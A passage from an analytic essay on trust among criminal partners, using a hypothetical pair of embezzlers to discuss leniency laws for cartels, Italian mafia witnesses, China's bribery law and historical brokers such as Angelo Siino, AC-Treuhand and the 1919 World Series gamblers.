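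His experience suggests a partial way round the villain's paradox. A record of paying honest debts is little evidence of whether a man would smuggle alcohol, but it is some evidence that he would pay his partners. Over ten years, Anna and Ben have gathered this kind of evidence about each other. Each knows whether the other meets deadlines, admits mistakes and keeps confidences. But neither knows whether the other would steal, which is the main information they lack and which someone else might be able to supply.

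### Cooperation without trust

Von Lampe and Johansen doubt that organised crime always needs trust, although many writers on the subject assume that trust holds it together. In the German cigarette trade, people recruited drivers to carry large loads after meeting them by chance in bars. Polish smugglers seem to have offered cigarettes to Vietnamese sellers they had never met, outside the housing blocks where the sellers lived. Von Lampe and Johansen suggest that each side may have felt safe because the other was also foreign and therefore unlikely to go to the police.

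Betrayal often had mild consequences. In Norway, some bootleggers came to no harm even though others had known for years that they were informers. The members of one network kept working together despite poor results, without realising that a leading figure was occasionally informing on his accomplices to protect himself.

Some offenders work with people they don't trust because refusing would leave them worse off. Others ignore the risk, or even enjoy it. Offenders can also take precautions that reduce the need for trust, such as staying anonymous or letting each person know only part of the business.

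Von Lampe and Johansen describe their evidence as anecdotal and note that both markets were relatively peaceful and in countries where people generally trust each other. Many of the participants may also have had little to lose. If a driver would lose only as much from betrayal as he would gain from the job, the threshold L/(g + L) is one half, and a short conversation in a bar might be enough to reach it. That conversation would do very little for Anna, who needs to be 90% sure of Ben. The smuggling cases are therefore strong evidence against the claim that criminals always need trust, but only weak evidence against the claim that distrust protects a bank or a weapons store.

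Desperate people may also accept worse odds. *Uncertainty, Cooperation and Crime* (McCarthy, Hagan and Cohen, 1998) proposed a theory of why people co-offend despite the risk, and tested it by surveying street youth in Toronto and Vancouver twice. According to the summary in *Does economic adversity breed criminal cooperation?* (Nguyen and McGloin, 2013), hardship makes offenders more willing to take risks and focuses them on what they might gain, which outweighs their uncertainty about a partner. Street youth are very different from salaried staff with careers to protect. But if the theory applies to offices at all, Ben's gambling debts could weaken the protection a company gets from distrust, even if he is no less honest than before and Anna knows no more about him.

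### The pairs nobody records

Arrest records can't show how many pairs were willing to offend together but held back because they distrusted each other. Suppose that in each of two cities, 90 willing pairs commit a crime and the police catch 30 of them. Another 10 willing pairs held back in the first city, and another 910 in the second. Both cities' records would show 30 arrested pairs, even though distrust stopped 10% of willing pairs in the first city and 91% in the second.

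The pairs that police catch may also differ from those they don't. Bright, Whelan and Morselli cite research by Lantz, who found that groups were more likely than lone offenders to be arrested for burglary and homicide, and that the risk rose with the size of the group. Some of that extra risk may come from partners who talk. Suppose 80% of the pairs who commit a crime are loyal, and police catch 10% of the loyal pairs and 40% of the disloyal ones. Loyal and disloyal pairs would then be equally common among those arrested. A researcher who studied only arrests would think offenders were worse at choosing partners than they are, because half the pairs in the sample would be disloyal, compared with one in five overall.

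Deciding who counts as a pair involves some guesswork. Bright, Lerner and colleagues assumed that people had offended together if the Sydney police had linked them to the same event. They left out public order offences because people arrested at a large protest may not have been working together.

Surveys can include people who decide not to offend. The American Society of Criminology (2021) describes research in which other people's participation sometimes made someone more willing to offend and sometimes less, and could first encourage and then deter the same person. The research measured stated intentions, which people may not act on. Someone might also back out of a group crime for reasons other than distrust, such as the attention a crowd attracts.

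Researchers could also ask former offenders about partners they rejected and crimes they abandoned because they could find nobody reliable. Employers could count the improper proposals that their staff report. Neither method would find two colleagues who never raised the subject. Researchers may have the best chance of detecting such pairs when something suddenly makes partners less reliable, such as a new reward for informing. If joint crimes then fell while similar crimes by lone offenders did not, the difference would roughly indicate how many pairs the added distrust had stopped, but not how many had already been holding back.

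## What happened when laws rewarded the first to confess

A leniency law gives offenders a new reason to distrust each other, and it takes effect on a known date, so researchers can compare recorded offences before and after it. Most of the evidence concerns cartels, because competition authorities have relied on leniency more than other enforcers have.

### Turning silence into a race

Suppose Anna and Ben have already stolen the $200,000, and there is a 5% chance that auditors will discover the fraud if neither of them reports it. Exposure would cost each of them $900,000. A new law gives full immunity to whoever reports first and returns the money. If both report, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows Anna's average result.

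| | Ben stays silent | Ben reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna stays silent | Gains $50,000 | Loses $900,000 |
| Anna reports | Gains nothing | Loses $450,000 |

Before the law was passed, Anna could only lose by reporting. Under the law, she still does better by staying silent if she is sure Ben will too, but she should report if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that he will report. Ben faces the same figures, so she also has to worry about how much he trusts her.

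If the chance of discovery by the auditors rises above 10%, Anna should report even if she trusts Ben completely. A cash reward of more than $50,000 would have the same effect without more auditing. Immunity alone is therefore a weak threat to a pair who trust each other and don't expect an investigation. Frisch (2016), in *The Effectiveness of the Dutch Leniency Program*, a master's thesis that reviews the theory, similarly concludes from earlier models that leniency works only if firms already fear the authority.

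### The American and European rules

The US Justice Department has offered its present form of leniency since 1993. The first company to report a cartel and meet the conditions escapes prosecution, and it can qualify even after an investigation has begun. Its executives can also escape prosecution if they cooperate, which matters because American courts send price-fixers to prison. Since 2022 a company has had to report promptly after discovering the offence. In March 2024 the department added protection for companies that find wrongdoing in a business they have acquired, according to A&O Shearman's *Global immunity and leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024*.

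The European Commission introduced its leniency programme in 1996 and still applies rules it adopted in 2006. The first company to provide the necessary evidence pays no fine. Later companies can have their fines cut by up to half if they add significant evidence, with larger cuts for those that come forward sooner. The Commission cannot imprison anyone. EU countries also run their own programmes, which the ECN+ directive has made more alike.

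The United States now also pays individuals who report cartels. An informant can receive up to 30% of the fine when it exceeds $1 million, and the Justice Department made its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* suggests that such rewards may push companies to seek leniency before an employee or customer reports them.

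### Inferring deterrence from discoveries

Nobody knows how many cartels exist. If an authority finds twice as many after a reform, it may have become better at finding them, or there may be more of them. If it finds fewer, the reform may have deterred cartels or led them to hide better.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tried to avoid this problem by looking at when cartels were discovered. The number of cartels cannot change much overnight, so a sudden jump in discoveries after a reform suggests better detection. A later fall may then mean that fewer cartels are left. In an invented example, ten cartels form each year before the reform, the authority finds 10% of the active ones, and another 10% break up unnoticed. The reform doubles the share the authority finds.

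| | Cartels formed each year | Active cartels | Cartels found each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the reform | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| First year after it | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Later, if it deters nobody | 10 | 33 | 6.7 |
| Later, if it deters a quarter of new cartels | 7.5 | 25 | 5 |

Discoveries eventually fall in both cases, because the authority is removing cartels faster than before. The size of the fall is the evidence of deterrence. In this example, a return to five discoveries a year means that fewer firms are starting cartels.

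Miller built a fuller model of this kind and applied it to all indictments and other formal charges in US cartel cases over 20 years. According to *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014), he found that discoveries rose around the time of the 1993 reform and later fell back to their earlier level. His statistical tests were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence.

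The inference depends on some cartels breaking up without ever being discovered. If none did, every cartel would eventually be in the records, and discoveries would return to their old level even if the reform deterred nobody. Miller also had only one reform in one country to study, and could not compare the figures with what would have happened without it. Anything else that changed American cartels or their prosecution at about the same time could have affected the figures.

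Results from Europe are less clear. Brenner (2009) studied 61 EU cartels from 1990 to 2003 and found no evidence that the Commission's first leniency programme had made collusion harder, although his data largely predate the effects of a 2002 revision. Frisch applied Miller's method to cartels that the Dutch authority convicted between 1998 and 2015, and found signs of better detection and partial evidence of deterrence. But the Netherlands banned cartels only in 1998 and introduced leniency in 2002, so his pre-leniency period covers four and a half years when the authority was still learning to enforce the ban.

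Firms also race to confess less than the theory suggests. Zhou and Gartner, in *Delays in Leniency Application*, studied 16 years of European Commission decisions and found that firms often apply long after their cartel has collapsed. In the United States, roughly 80% to 90% of applications arrived after an investigation had begun, according to Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015) in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders*. Many of these applications must have helped prosecutors convict cartels without causing their breakup. The possibility of a later confession might still have deterred other firms from colluding, but a count of applications cannot show that.

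### Mafia witnesses in Italy

Since 1991 Italy has tried to break omertà, the mafia's code of silence, by offering reduced punishment, protection and money to former mafiosi who cooperate with prosecutors. In *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime* (2014), Piccolo, Immordino and colleagues modelled the policy and compared Italian data from before and after the law. They concluded that the law appears to have strengthened both deterrence and prosecution, and that its success depended partly on how efficient the courts were.

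Courts matter because a witness offers the state help in winning a conviction. A mafioso who expects the trial to drag on for years, or a corrupt official to bury it, has less reason to talk, and his boss has less reason to fear him. In the team's 2009 working paper, *Accomplice-Witnesses, Organized Crime and Corruption*, the best level of amnesty also depends on how well the state protects witnesses, how reliable their testimony is, how much outside help the criminals have, and how closely they stick together. The model predicts that the conviction rate will be lower when there are more witnesses, and the paper reports that the available evidence is consistent with this. A prosecutor who measured success by the number of people willing to talk could therefore be badly misled.

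The effect of the witness law is hard to separate from the other things that happened to the mafia in those years. In 1992 the Sicilian mafia murdered the prosecutors Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, and the state responded by sending soldiers to Sicily and isolating mafia prisoners much more strictly. Stricter isolation also makes cooperation more attractive, so some witnesses may have cooperated as much to escape it as to gain the new reward. The finding about courts is a little more persuasive than the simple comparison over time, because a nationwide crackdown would not obviously work better where trials were efficient.

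### Leniency for both sides in China

China changed its bribery law in 1997 so that people were no longer guilty for paying a "harassment bribe", one that an official demands for something the person is entitled to, such as a passport. Taking the money remained a crime. People who paid other bribes could get lenient treatment if they confessed before an investigation began. Officials who had taken bribes below a certain size could also get lenient treatment, without having to confess first.

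The first part resembles a 2011 proposal by the economist Kaushik Basu. If paying a bribe is legal and taking one is not, the payer can report the official and get the money back. In 2012, Xingxing Li, a scholar of Chinese law, argued that China had already tried this and that it had failed because officials retaliated.

Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption and Asymmetric Sanctions*, reply that the Chinese law is a different policy from Basu's scheme because it allows leniency for officials. Suppose a citizen regularly needs a permit worth $100 to him, and the official wants $40 for it. Paying leaves him $60 better off each time. If he reports the official under Basu's scheme, he keeps the permit, gets his $40 back and deals with someone new next time. Under the Chinese law, the official may get off lightly and stay in the job. If she then refuses him the next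 permit, he gains $100 over two visits by reporting her but would have gained $120 by paying quietly, so he pays unless he is very impatient.

In their model, even leniency for the payer alone makes no difference when the bribe buys something illegal. The payer gets his money back but loses what he bought, so he gains nothing by reporting. A large enough reward would change that. Anna is in the same position when she trusts Ben and has no reason to fear the auditors.

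Perrotta Berlin and colleagues found that corruption convictions fell by about 30% around 1997 and stayed down. This doesn't fit Miller's reasoning, by which better detection should have raised convictions at first, and worse detection should have lowered them at first, then gradually raised them as bribery became safer. The researchers suggest that bribery adjusts faster than a cartel, because an official can decide again with each visitor whether to take a bribe.

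They read a random sample of 171 court cases from 1986 to 2010, with 255 defendants. The share of defendants who received leniency rose from 37% to 64% after the reform. The average bribe, adjusted for inflation, rose from 486,000 to about 1.3 million yuan, and the officials tended to be more senior. Harassment bribes fell from 12.5% to 8.8% of the cases, a difference that could be due to chance. They favor the explanation that the authorities had stopped pursuing small bribes, and that the government may have intended to tolerate them.

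This is plausible but not certain. China's economy was growing very fast, so bribes would probably have grown by more than inflation anyway. The difference in average size is also only borderline statistically significant. An earlier version of the research, *Leniency, Asymmetric Punishment and Corruption*, allowed that under specific assumptions the fall in convictions could reflect better deterrence. The journal version, *Asymmetric Sanctions and Corruption* (Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2026), keeps the warning that leniency for both sides can weaken the incentive to report, but says little about how a law that rewarded only one side would have worked.

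### How colluders can use leniency

A cartel can use the offer of immunity to threaten its own members. In some of the models that Frisch reviews, a firm that catches a partner undercutting the agreed price reports the cartel, takes the immunity and leaves the cheat to pay the fine. The threat is believable because the victim loses little by carrying it out. But a cheat who expects this may report first, as cheats did in the laboratory experiment by Bigoni and colleagues. The threat works better against firms that hope to cheat unnoticed.

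Discounts on fines can also make collusion cheaper. Suppose a cartel would earn a firm $10 million, with a one-in-five chance of a $60 million fine. The expected fine is $12 million, so the firm stays out. If it can count on a 30% reduction for cooperating once an investigation begins, the expected fine falls to $8.4 million and the cartel becomes worthwhile. Spagnolo and Marvão, in *Cartels and Leniency*, warn that an authority may win many convictions this way while deterring fewer cartels. Reserving most of the benefit for the first firm to confess reduces this danger, though the authority may lose evidence that later firms could have supplied.

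In a model by Marx and colleagues, firms that collude in several products may form a "sacrificial" cartel in a minor product and confess to it, to reduce their risk of conviction in a more valuable one. The result applies when the authority links its leniency offers across products.

The cartels that survive leniency may also be the more stable ones, as the students' cartels in Rome suggested. This is hard to check in real markets because stable cartels are the least likely to appear in the data.

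### Why fewer firms came forward

Leniency applications fell by 65% between 2015 and 2021 across 51 jurisdictions, and by 58% in those belonging to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These figures come from *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a paper for the OECD's competition committee. The pandemic cannot be the main reason, because the average number of applications was already 42% lower in 2019 than in 2015.

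The most encouraging explanation for the fall in applications is that the laws deterred cartels. Applications fell faster than cartel decisions, roughly as one would expect if fewer cartels were left to report. Lapenta thinks this explanation is too optimistic and cites studies suggesting that the share of cartels that escape detection is high and has been fairly stable for decades.

Private lawsuits are a common alternative explanation. Immunity from a fine doesn't necessarily protect a company from customers who sue over the prices they paid, and a confession may prompt them to sue. Lapenta lists other possible causes, including paperwork, the risk of criminal charges, and the difficulty of applying in several countries at once, and concludes that none is sufficient alone. A 2024 paper on the Italian authority, summarised in PYMNTS's *Declining Trend in Leniency* (2024), also finds the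 link with lawsuits far from clear.

Authorities may have weakened their leniency programmes by relying on them. In one review that Lapenta cites, all but two of the European Commission's cartel decisions between 2006 and 2017 began with an immunity applicant. When an authority waits for confessions, firms have less to fear from staying silent. In Anna's table, the chance that the auditors will find the fraud drops, which makes silence more valuable. The Commission opened only six cartel investigations between 2020 and 2024, according to Linklaters' *Leniency is back*.

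Leniency applications now seem to be recovering. The Commission's director for cartels has reported a rise (Freshfields, *European Commission Says Leniency Returns*), and the French authority has seen one too. In January 2026 the French authority published a survey of more than 60 competition practitioners. It found that lawsuits weigh more heavily than they used to, but that the main reasons for applying are still the prospect of a much smaller fine and a raid that has already taken place (Mondaq, *French Competition Authority Study on the Leniency Programme*, 2026). If applications can rise while lawsuits are increasing, lawsuits are probably not decisive.

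According to Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026), Britain's competition authority wants the first firm to confess to be immune from private damages as well as fines, but the European Commission rejects that approach. Full immunity would make betrayal more attractive, but it could leave customers with fewer companies to recover their losses from.

### What a broker would have to outbid

A guarantor who wants to keep Ben quiet has to compete with these offers. In the earlier example, Ben kept $80,000 by staying loyal and could get $400,000 by informing, so the guarantor had to threaten him with an expected loss of $320,000. Every dollar the state adds to the reward raises that figure by a dollar. If Ben could claim 30% of a $10 million fine, as an American cartel informant might, the guarantor would have to threaten him with an expected loss of at least $2.92 million, while earning $40,000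 from the pair.

The state can also make the threat harder to carry out. If the guarantor can reach only one informer in ten because of witness protection, the punishment has to be as bad as losing $3.2 million to keep the expected loss at $320,000. Italy's law weakened a mafia boss's threats in both ways, by rewarding informers and protecting them. For many small bribes, China's law instead left the official able to punish the person who reported her.

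Timing favours the state as well. The guarantor has to set Ben's deposit before the theft, but Ben can inform years later under whatever law then applies. If the deposit is $320,000 and the reward later rises by $100,000, the deposit is no longer large enough. The guarantor could ask Ben for another $100,000, but Ben would have trouble telling that request from blackmail and might decide to report at that point.

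## Human brokers in case records

Anna's guarantor and his fees are hypothetical. Real brokers appear in confessions, court judgments and settlements with prosecutors. These records show what brokers sold and why customers believed them, but nearly all the records come from arrangements that somebody exposed.

### A reputation for violence

Gambetta quotes a coachman in Naples who complained in 1863 that he had bought a dreadful horse, which went only where it liked and fell over on slopes. The coachman explained that he used to have a protector, a member of the Camorra who controlled the horse market, checked the sales and took a tip from both buyer and seller. The protector was now in jail, so the coachman had had to buy the horse without him.

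This man did several of the things that Anna might want from a broker. He vouched for the horse, checked the sale and probably steered buyers to particular sellers. Gambetta presumes that sellers behaved because they knew he was tough. Fear of this kind takes little effort to maintain. Many mafiosi began their careers with violent acts and then lived off the reputation. Anna's guarantor needed a very large threat to earn a small fee, which is much better business for a man with such a reputation than for someone who must make each threat credible separately.

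The broker's guarantee covered only his own customers. A year earlier he had helped the coachman sell a blind horse as a good one. Gambetta suggests that the buyer may have been a passing customer who was not worth protecting, or that the sale reminded everyone else what happens to people without protection. A mafioso also has practical reasons not to guarantee a whole market, because he could not watch every sale or collect from every seller.

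Members of the Mafia also get a form of insurance. According to an Italian parliamentary inquiry, the organisation spends part of its proceeds on prisoners, fugitives and lawyers' fees. In terms of the model, this reduces what a loyal member loses when somebody informs on him and gives an arrested member something to lose by talking.

The insurance and the threat both failed with Tommaso Buscetta, a mafioso who decided to confess in 1983 after other mafiosi had murdered half of his family. His confession brought nearly 500 people to trial in Palermo. A threat against someone's relatives loses its force once it has been carried out, and Gambetta notes that most of the other people who went over to the police were widows of men the Mafia had killed.

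### Sharing out public contracts

Firms that secretly agree not to compete face Anna and Ben's problem on a larger scale. Gambetta and Reuter (1996), in *Conspiracy among the many*, argue that the Mafia's most important service to legal industries in Sicily and the United States was enforcing agreements that divided the market among independent firms. They call this protection "occasionally rapacious and unreliable" but often genuine, and they think the firms' owners frequently benefited most from it.

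A small model shows why the number of firms matters. Suppose builders take turns winning public contracts, each worth a profit of 1, while the others deliberately bid too high. A builder who slightly underbids the one whose turn it is earns the profit of 1, but the arrangement then collapses and nobody profits from later contracts.

Let n be the number of builders and δ the discount factor from one contract to the next. The builder who has just had his turn is the most tempted to cheat, because his next turn comes n − 1 contracts after the current one. For him, waiting is worth δⁿ⁻¹/(1 − δⁿ) times the profit from one contract. If δ is 0.9, this multiple is slightly more than 1 with seven builders, so they can police themselves. It falls to 0.84 with eight, which is too low, and to 0.15 with twenty. An outsider could still keep the twenty from cheating by threatening any cheat with an expected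 loss of 0.85 times the profit from one contract.

GI-TOC's *Once upon a time in Palermo* (2022) describes how the Mafia captured the city's public tenders during a construction boom that ran from the 1950s to the early 1990s. Angelo Siino was one of the two leading figures in the system that eventually shared out the contracts. In testimony reproduced in a report to the Italian Parliament, Giovanni Brusca, the mafioso who detonated the bomb that killed Falcone, said that Siino divided the contracts among firms and collected two payments, one for the Mafia families of each area and one for politicians. Siino and a contractor named Cataldo Farinella sorted out minor obstacles. Brusca dealt with the serious ones in person, which presumably strengthened Siino's authority.

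Brusca's testimony also shows how much vouching a single introduction could require. He wanted public money for a series of industrial estates, with individual jobs worth up to 40 billion lire, and Salvo Lima was the politician who could get it. Brusca first went to Ignazio Salvo, who knew Lima but had never discussed contracts with him and thought he would find it harder to pass on the bribes. Salvo advised Brusca to send a builder who was already on good terms with Lima, and promised to tell Lima beforehand that the work mattered to "friends". Siino and Farinella hesitated but went, and Lima helped get the projects funded. He also warned them that other political factions would hold up the money unless they were paid too.

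The guarantee was weaker for the politicians than for the builders. Brusca admitted that he and Siino kept part of the money meant for politicians because they had problems of their own to solve. A politician who receives his bribe through a collector can't easily check how much the builders paid.

Siino later had a similar experience as a customer. He said in court that he gave Lima 400 million lire in March 1991 to avoid arrest, on the understanding that Lima had to bribe somebody. The authorities arrested Siino that summer anyway. When Siino's wife asked Lima why, he blamed Falcone's attention to the case. Siino had no good way of knowing whether Lima had tried and failed or had kept the money, just as Dixit's customers had difficulty telling a dishonest broker from bad luck.

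A promise to fix a trial can be useful to the person making it even if it is mostly empty. The parliamentary report finds that attempts to fix trials through politicians seem to have achieved very little. Many criminals still believed they worked, and Mafia leaders sometimes used that belief as a psychological hold over junior members.

Siino, who had collected for both sides, later cooperated with the courts as a witness. By the early 2000s, investigators thought that other methods had replaced his centralised system, but they were still finding tenders rigged from the funding stage to the award.

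### Who creates the danger?

A common objection to treating the Mafia as a guarantor is that it creates much of the insecurity from which it sells protection. The Italian Parliament's inquiry gives an example from a judge's order of March 2005. The Mafia had commissioned outsiders to rob businesses so that the owners would agree to pay protection money. In Licata, on the south coast, attackers damaged subcontractors' property to make them break with the firms that had won public contracts, and attacked those firms to make them hire machinery, drivers and labourers through the Mafia.

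A protector can profit from insecurity without hiring robbers. The economist Oriana Bandiera points out that a landowner who buys protection deflects thieves onto his neighbours. Suppose thieves carry out twelve raids a year on twelve farms. If six owners pay for protection and the thieves move to the other six farms, each unprotected farm suffers two raids instead of one. Its owner will pay more for protection, although the total number of raids has not changed. Bandiera used a parliamentary survey of 1881 to show that the Mafia was more likely to be active in towns where land was divided among more owners, which fits this account.

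These findings seriously weaken the idea that the Mafia made Sicily safer or richer, but they don't rule out that it could enforce agreements between colluders. Builders who rig a tender need somebody to stop the others from cheating, and a man who also robs shopkeepers can still do that. Italian courts distinguish between businesspeople who exploit their contact with the Mafia, and so are buying a service, and victims of extortion, who get nothing from it but harm.

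The size of each group is hard to estimate. Gambetta (1993), in *Sicilian Mafia*, relied heavily on the confessions of eight mafiosi and the trials that followed, and mafiosi have an interest in describing themselves as protectors. Builders on trial have an interest in describing themselves as victims of extortion, who get more sympathy than members of a cartel. Some builders may have moved from one group to the other, having paid willingly at first and then found that they couldn't stop.

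### The consultants who kept the cartel's figures

AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich, acted as a broker for two cartels without being able to use violence. The cartels' members made heat stabilisers, additives that protect plastics from heat damage, and they fixed prices and shared out sales quotas and customers across Europe until 2000. AC-Treuhand's ordinary business was running trade associations, which included collecting market statistics and auditing the figures at members' premises. It did much the same work for the cartels.

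According to the European Court of Justice's *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the consultancy, in return for a fee, organised and took part in meetings, supplied the producers with data on each other's sales, offered to moderate when they quarrelled, and encouraged them to compromise. PYMNTS's *Brussels Court of Justice rules against cartel facilitators* adds that the consultancy hosted regular meetings at its own offices and monitored whether members kept to the agreements.

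Of the six services in Anna's list, AC-Treuhand mainly supplied the checking of performance. A producer whose sales fall cannot tell whether demand is weak or a rival is exceeding its quota, and each producer has a reason to understate its own sales. AC-Treuhand sold no stabilisers, so it gained nothing by favouring one producer's figures over another's. This neutrality and its experience of doing the same job lawfully probably made it credible. The judgment doesn't describe AC-Treuhand holding deposits or punishing cheats. AC-Treuhand could show the others that a member had oversold, but it was up to them to respond.

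Using AC-Treuhand also did not protect the heat-stabiliser producers from each other's confessions. They met face to face, so any of them could name the rest. Chemtura, one of the producers, revealed the cartels to the European Commission and paid no fine under the leniency rules. Akzo had done the same in an earlier case involving organic peroxides, another group of industrial chemicals, where AC-Treuhand had also served the cartel. The quality of the consultancy's statistics did not stop a client from informing in either case. If anything, good records and regular meetings give the first firm that confesses more evidence to offer.

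The broker's penalties were small. In the organic peroxides case the Commission imposed a symbolic fine, as Noerr's *European Court of Justice landmark ruling establishing liability of cartel facilitator* (2015) reports. In the heat stabilisers case it imposed two fines of €174,000 each. K&L Gates' *CJEU Sends Clear Warning to "Cartel Facilitators"* puts the total fines for all the companies at €173 million, so the consultancy's share was about 0.2%. The Commission held it liable for a little over six years in one cartel and almost seven in the other. A fee of €28,000 a year from each cartel would have covered the fines.

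AC-Treuhand argued that it should not have been fined at all. It said that the law prohibited agreements between competitors, that it had never competed in these markets, and that no earlier case would have warned it that its services were illegal. The Court replied that nothing in the wording of the prohibition limits it to firms in the affected market. AC-Treuhand had known what the producers were doing, and the whole purpose of its contracts was to help them do it. According to WiredGov's *Antitrust* (2015), this was the Court's first ruling on firms that facilitate cartels.

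Besides allowing larger fines, the ruling may have given clients a reason to distrust their consultancy. A consultancy that cannot be punished has no reason to seek immunity, so its clients need not worry that it will confess to save itself. Once it can be fined, it has the same reason to confess as they do.

### The agent who carries the bribe

Intermediaries are very common in recorded cases of foreign bribery. The OECD's *Foreign Bribery and the Role of Intermediaries, Managers and Gender* (2020) examined 115 cases against companies that ended in a court decision or a settlement between January 2014 and June 2018. An intermediary was involved in 93 of them, or 81%, and almost always made at least one of the payments directly. The OECD's previous study, which went back to 1999, put the share at 75%, but it also covered cases against individuals, so the difference is weak evidence of a rise.

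The 81% describes cases that prosecutors concluded, and nobody knows how far it applies to other bribes. An agent's commission leaves a contract and a bank transfer for investigators to find, which could make such schemes easier to prove. If an intermediary made a case four times as likely to end up in the study, the true share of bribes with an intermediary would be about 51%. But a good agent may also keep a scheme hidden. If an intermediary made a case half as likely to be included, the true share would be about 89%.

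The figure also covers people who did very different jobs. In one American case, a company's chief lawyer paid a Colombian official directly. In another, an in-house lawyer at a Singapore-based company wrote false agreements to disguise payments to an agent, knowing the agent would pass some of the money to Brazilian officials. Accountants or auditors took part in 40 of the 115 cases, most often by making the books look lawful. Such help deceives outsiders, but it doesn't assure a company that the official will keep his word.

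Baez Camargo and Costa (2025), in *Understanding the enemy*, separate these jobs more carefully. They draw on more than 15 years of research in countries including Uganda, Tanzania, Italy and Mexico, and identify six roles in corrupt networks:

| Role | What the person does |
| --- | --- |
| Seeker | Wants a service or contract that the rules would deny or delay |
| Doer | Has the official power to provide it |
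| Broker | Connects seekers with officials |
| Facilitator | Works inside the public office and guides the request through it |
| Intermediary | Negotiates for the insiders and hides who they are |
| Instigator | Organises the whole scheme, often from a senior post |

Baez Camargo and Costa use "broker" more narrowly than it is used for Anna's outsider, who might do the work of both their broker and their intermediary. One of their brokers in Uganda helps people with land matters. He has little capital, but he knows many officials in the land registry and pays them for each transaction, so his clients' business moves quickly. His clients can trust him to deliver mainly because he will need the same officials again, and the officials have a similar reason to trust him. He has a lasting relationship with each side, as Dixit's broker does, and it requires no violence.

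In a Ugandan driving-licence scheme, applicants paid to get a licence without a proper test. An intermediary kept them away from the police inspector of vehicles who ran the scheme, so an applicant who later went to the authorities could name the intermediary but perhaps not the inspector. The examiners also regularly failed some applicants who hadn't paid, to make the results look normal.

Brokers of this kind have few ways to punish an official who takes the money and does nothing. Baez Camargo and Costa do find punishments in corrupt networks, such as exclusion from future deals, blackmail and threats to a person's career. Those in power may also enforce anti-corruption law selectively against disloyal members. But mostly senior insiders can use these punishments. A foreign company's agent can do little more than stop bringing business to an official, a threat that works much better on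 someone who expects more bribes than on someone about to retire.

The OECD's sample includes only arrangements that ended with a penalty for a company. But Baez Camargo and Costa write that networks often go dormant once they have achieved their aim, and that their members revive them when they need each other again.

### The gamblers who did not pay

The 1919 World Series, American baseball's championship, is a well-known case of a paymaster who defaulted. The Chicago White Sox lost to the Cincinnati Reds five games to three, and eight Chicago players later faced charges of conspiring with gamblers to lose.

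The players needed each other, as Anna and Ben do. One man playing badly may not change the result of a team game, and no pitcher started every game. The accused included Chicago's two leading pitchers, Eddie Cicotte and Lefty Williams, who between them started all five games the team lost. The players needed outsiders to provide the money, but not to find willing partners, because they recruited each other.

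Bill Burns, a former pitcher, and his associate Billy Maharg carried offers between the players and richer gamblers. By Burns's account, the players were to receive $100,000 in instalments of $20,000, one after each defeat. They lost the first game but got nothing. The gamblers said the money was tied up in bets. They lost the second and got $10,000. Chicago then won the third game, and Burns and Maharg, who had bet on another defeat, lost heavily. The pitcher that day was not part of the plot and may just have pitched well, so the win was not necessarily the players' revenge.

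Because the gamblers paid in instalments, they had a reason to keep paying only while they still needed the players to lose. After each defeat the gamblers had already won their bets, and the players could only threaten to start winning, so after the last defeat the gamblers had no reason to pay. This is the same problem as the last theft, with the gamblers as the partner who expects no future business.

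Cicotte seems to have seen the danger, since he told a grand jury that he had insisted on being paid in advance and had received $10,000 before the first game. Advance payment protects the player but moves the risk to the gambler, because a paid player can still try to win. Joe Jackson, the team's best hitter, testified that his teammates had promised him $20,000 but that he received $5,000, and he could not be sure who had kept the rest. Many historians suspect Chick Gandil, the player who handled much of the money, so some of the apparent default may have been theft by a teammate.

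No neutral party held the $100,000, and if the gamblers didn't pay, the players could not punish them after the Series or complain to anyone in authority. The claim that the offer had a wealthy backer was perhaps the main thing that made it believable, and the players could not check that claim.

The go-betweens also talked. In September 1920 Maharg told the story to a Philadelphia newspaper, and within days Cicotte, Jackson and Williams had testified before the grand jury. Burns became a leading prosecution witness in return for immunity. In August 1921 a jury acquitted the players, who had received only part of the money, but baseball's new commissioner banned all eight for life.

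### A guarantee or only an introduction

The four cases supplied very different combinations of the services that Anna might buy.

| Service | Mafia | AC-Treuhand | Agents in foreign bribery | World Series gamblers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding partners | Yes | Not its recorded role | Yes | Partly |
| Vouching | Yes | Not its recorded role | Often | Only by claiming a rich backer |
| Holding payment | Collected and passed on bribes, with some theft | No | Passed on bribes | No |
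| Checking performance | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Not needed, as the scores were public |
| Punishing betrayal | Yes | No | Mostly by withholding business | No |
| Keeping partners unknown to each other | Rarely | No | Often | Partly |

Only the Mafia clearly sold a full guarantee, and mainly to the people it chose to protect. AC-Treuhand made one kind of promise easier to check. A typical agent offered an introduction and some distance between the parties, backed by his wish to keep working. The gamblers' promise depended on their own honesty.

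None of these brokers held the money as a neutral party who had to release it once both sides had done their part. Siino and the bribery agents handled payments, but they could take a share for themselves, and Siino did. A neutral holder was what Jackson and his teammates most obviously lacked. One would have been hard to hire, because anyone they trusted with $100,000 would have had the same temptation to keep it as the gamblers had.

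The guarantees also prevented cheating much better than they prevented confession. Brusca and Siino could discipline a builder who bid out of turn, and AC-Treuhand could expose a producer who exceeded its quota, but the schemes still collapsed when a member, a client or a broker went to the authorities or the press. In the model, the guarantor's weak point was that he might inform, and Buscetta, Siino, Burns and Maharg all eventually did.

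That list probably overstates how often brokers talk. Historians know a great deal about these men because they talked, and a broker who kept quiet until he died would have left very little to study. Failed brokers are over-represented for the same reason. The records are more useful for showing what a working guarantee required while it lasted, which in the Sicilian case was a feared organisation with a long-established hold on its territory. Few people who could sell Anna an introduction to Ben would have comparable backing.

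## Escrow and guarantee services in online criminal markets

Online criminal markets routinely sell escrow, which the White Sox players lacked when they needed someone neutral to hold their $100,000. Most of the buyers never meet each other, so these markets should be where an outsider's guarantee is most likely to replace trust between wrongdoers.

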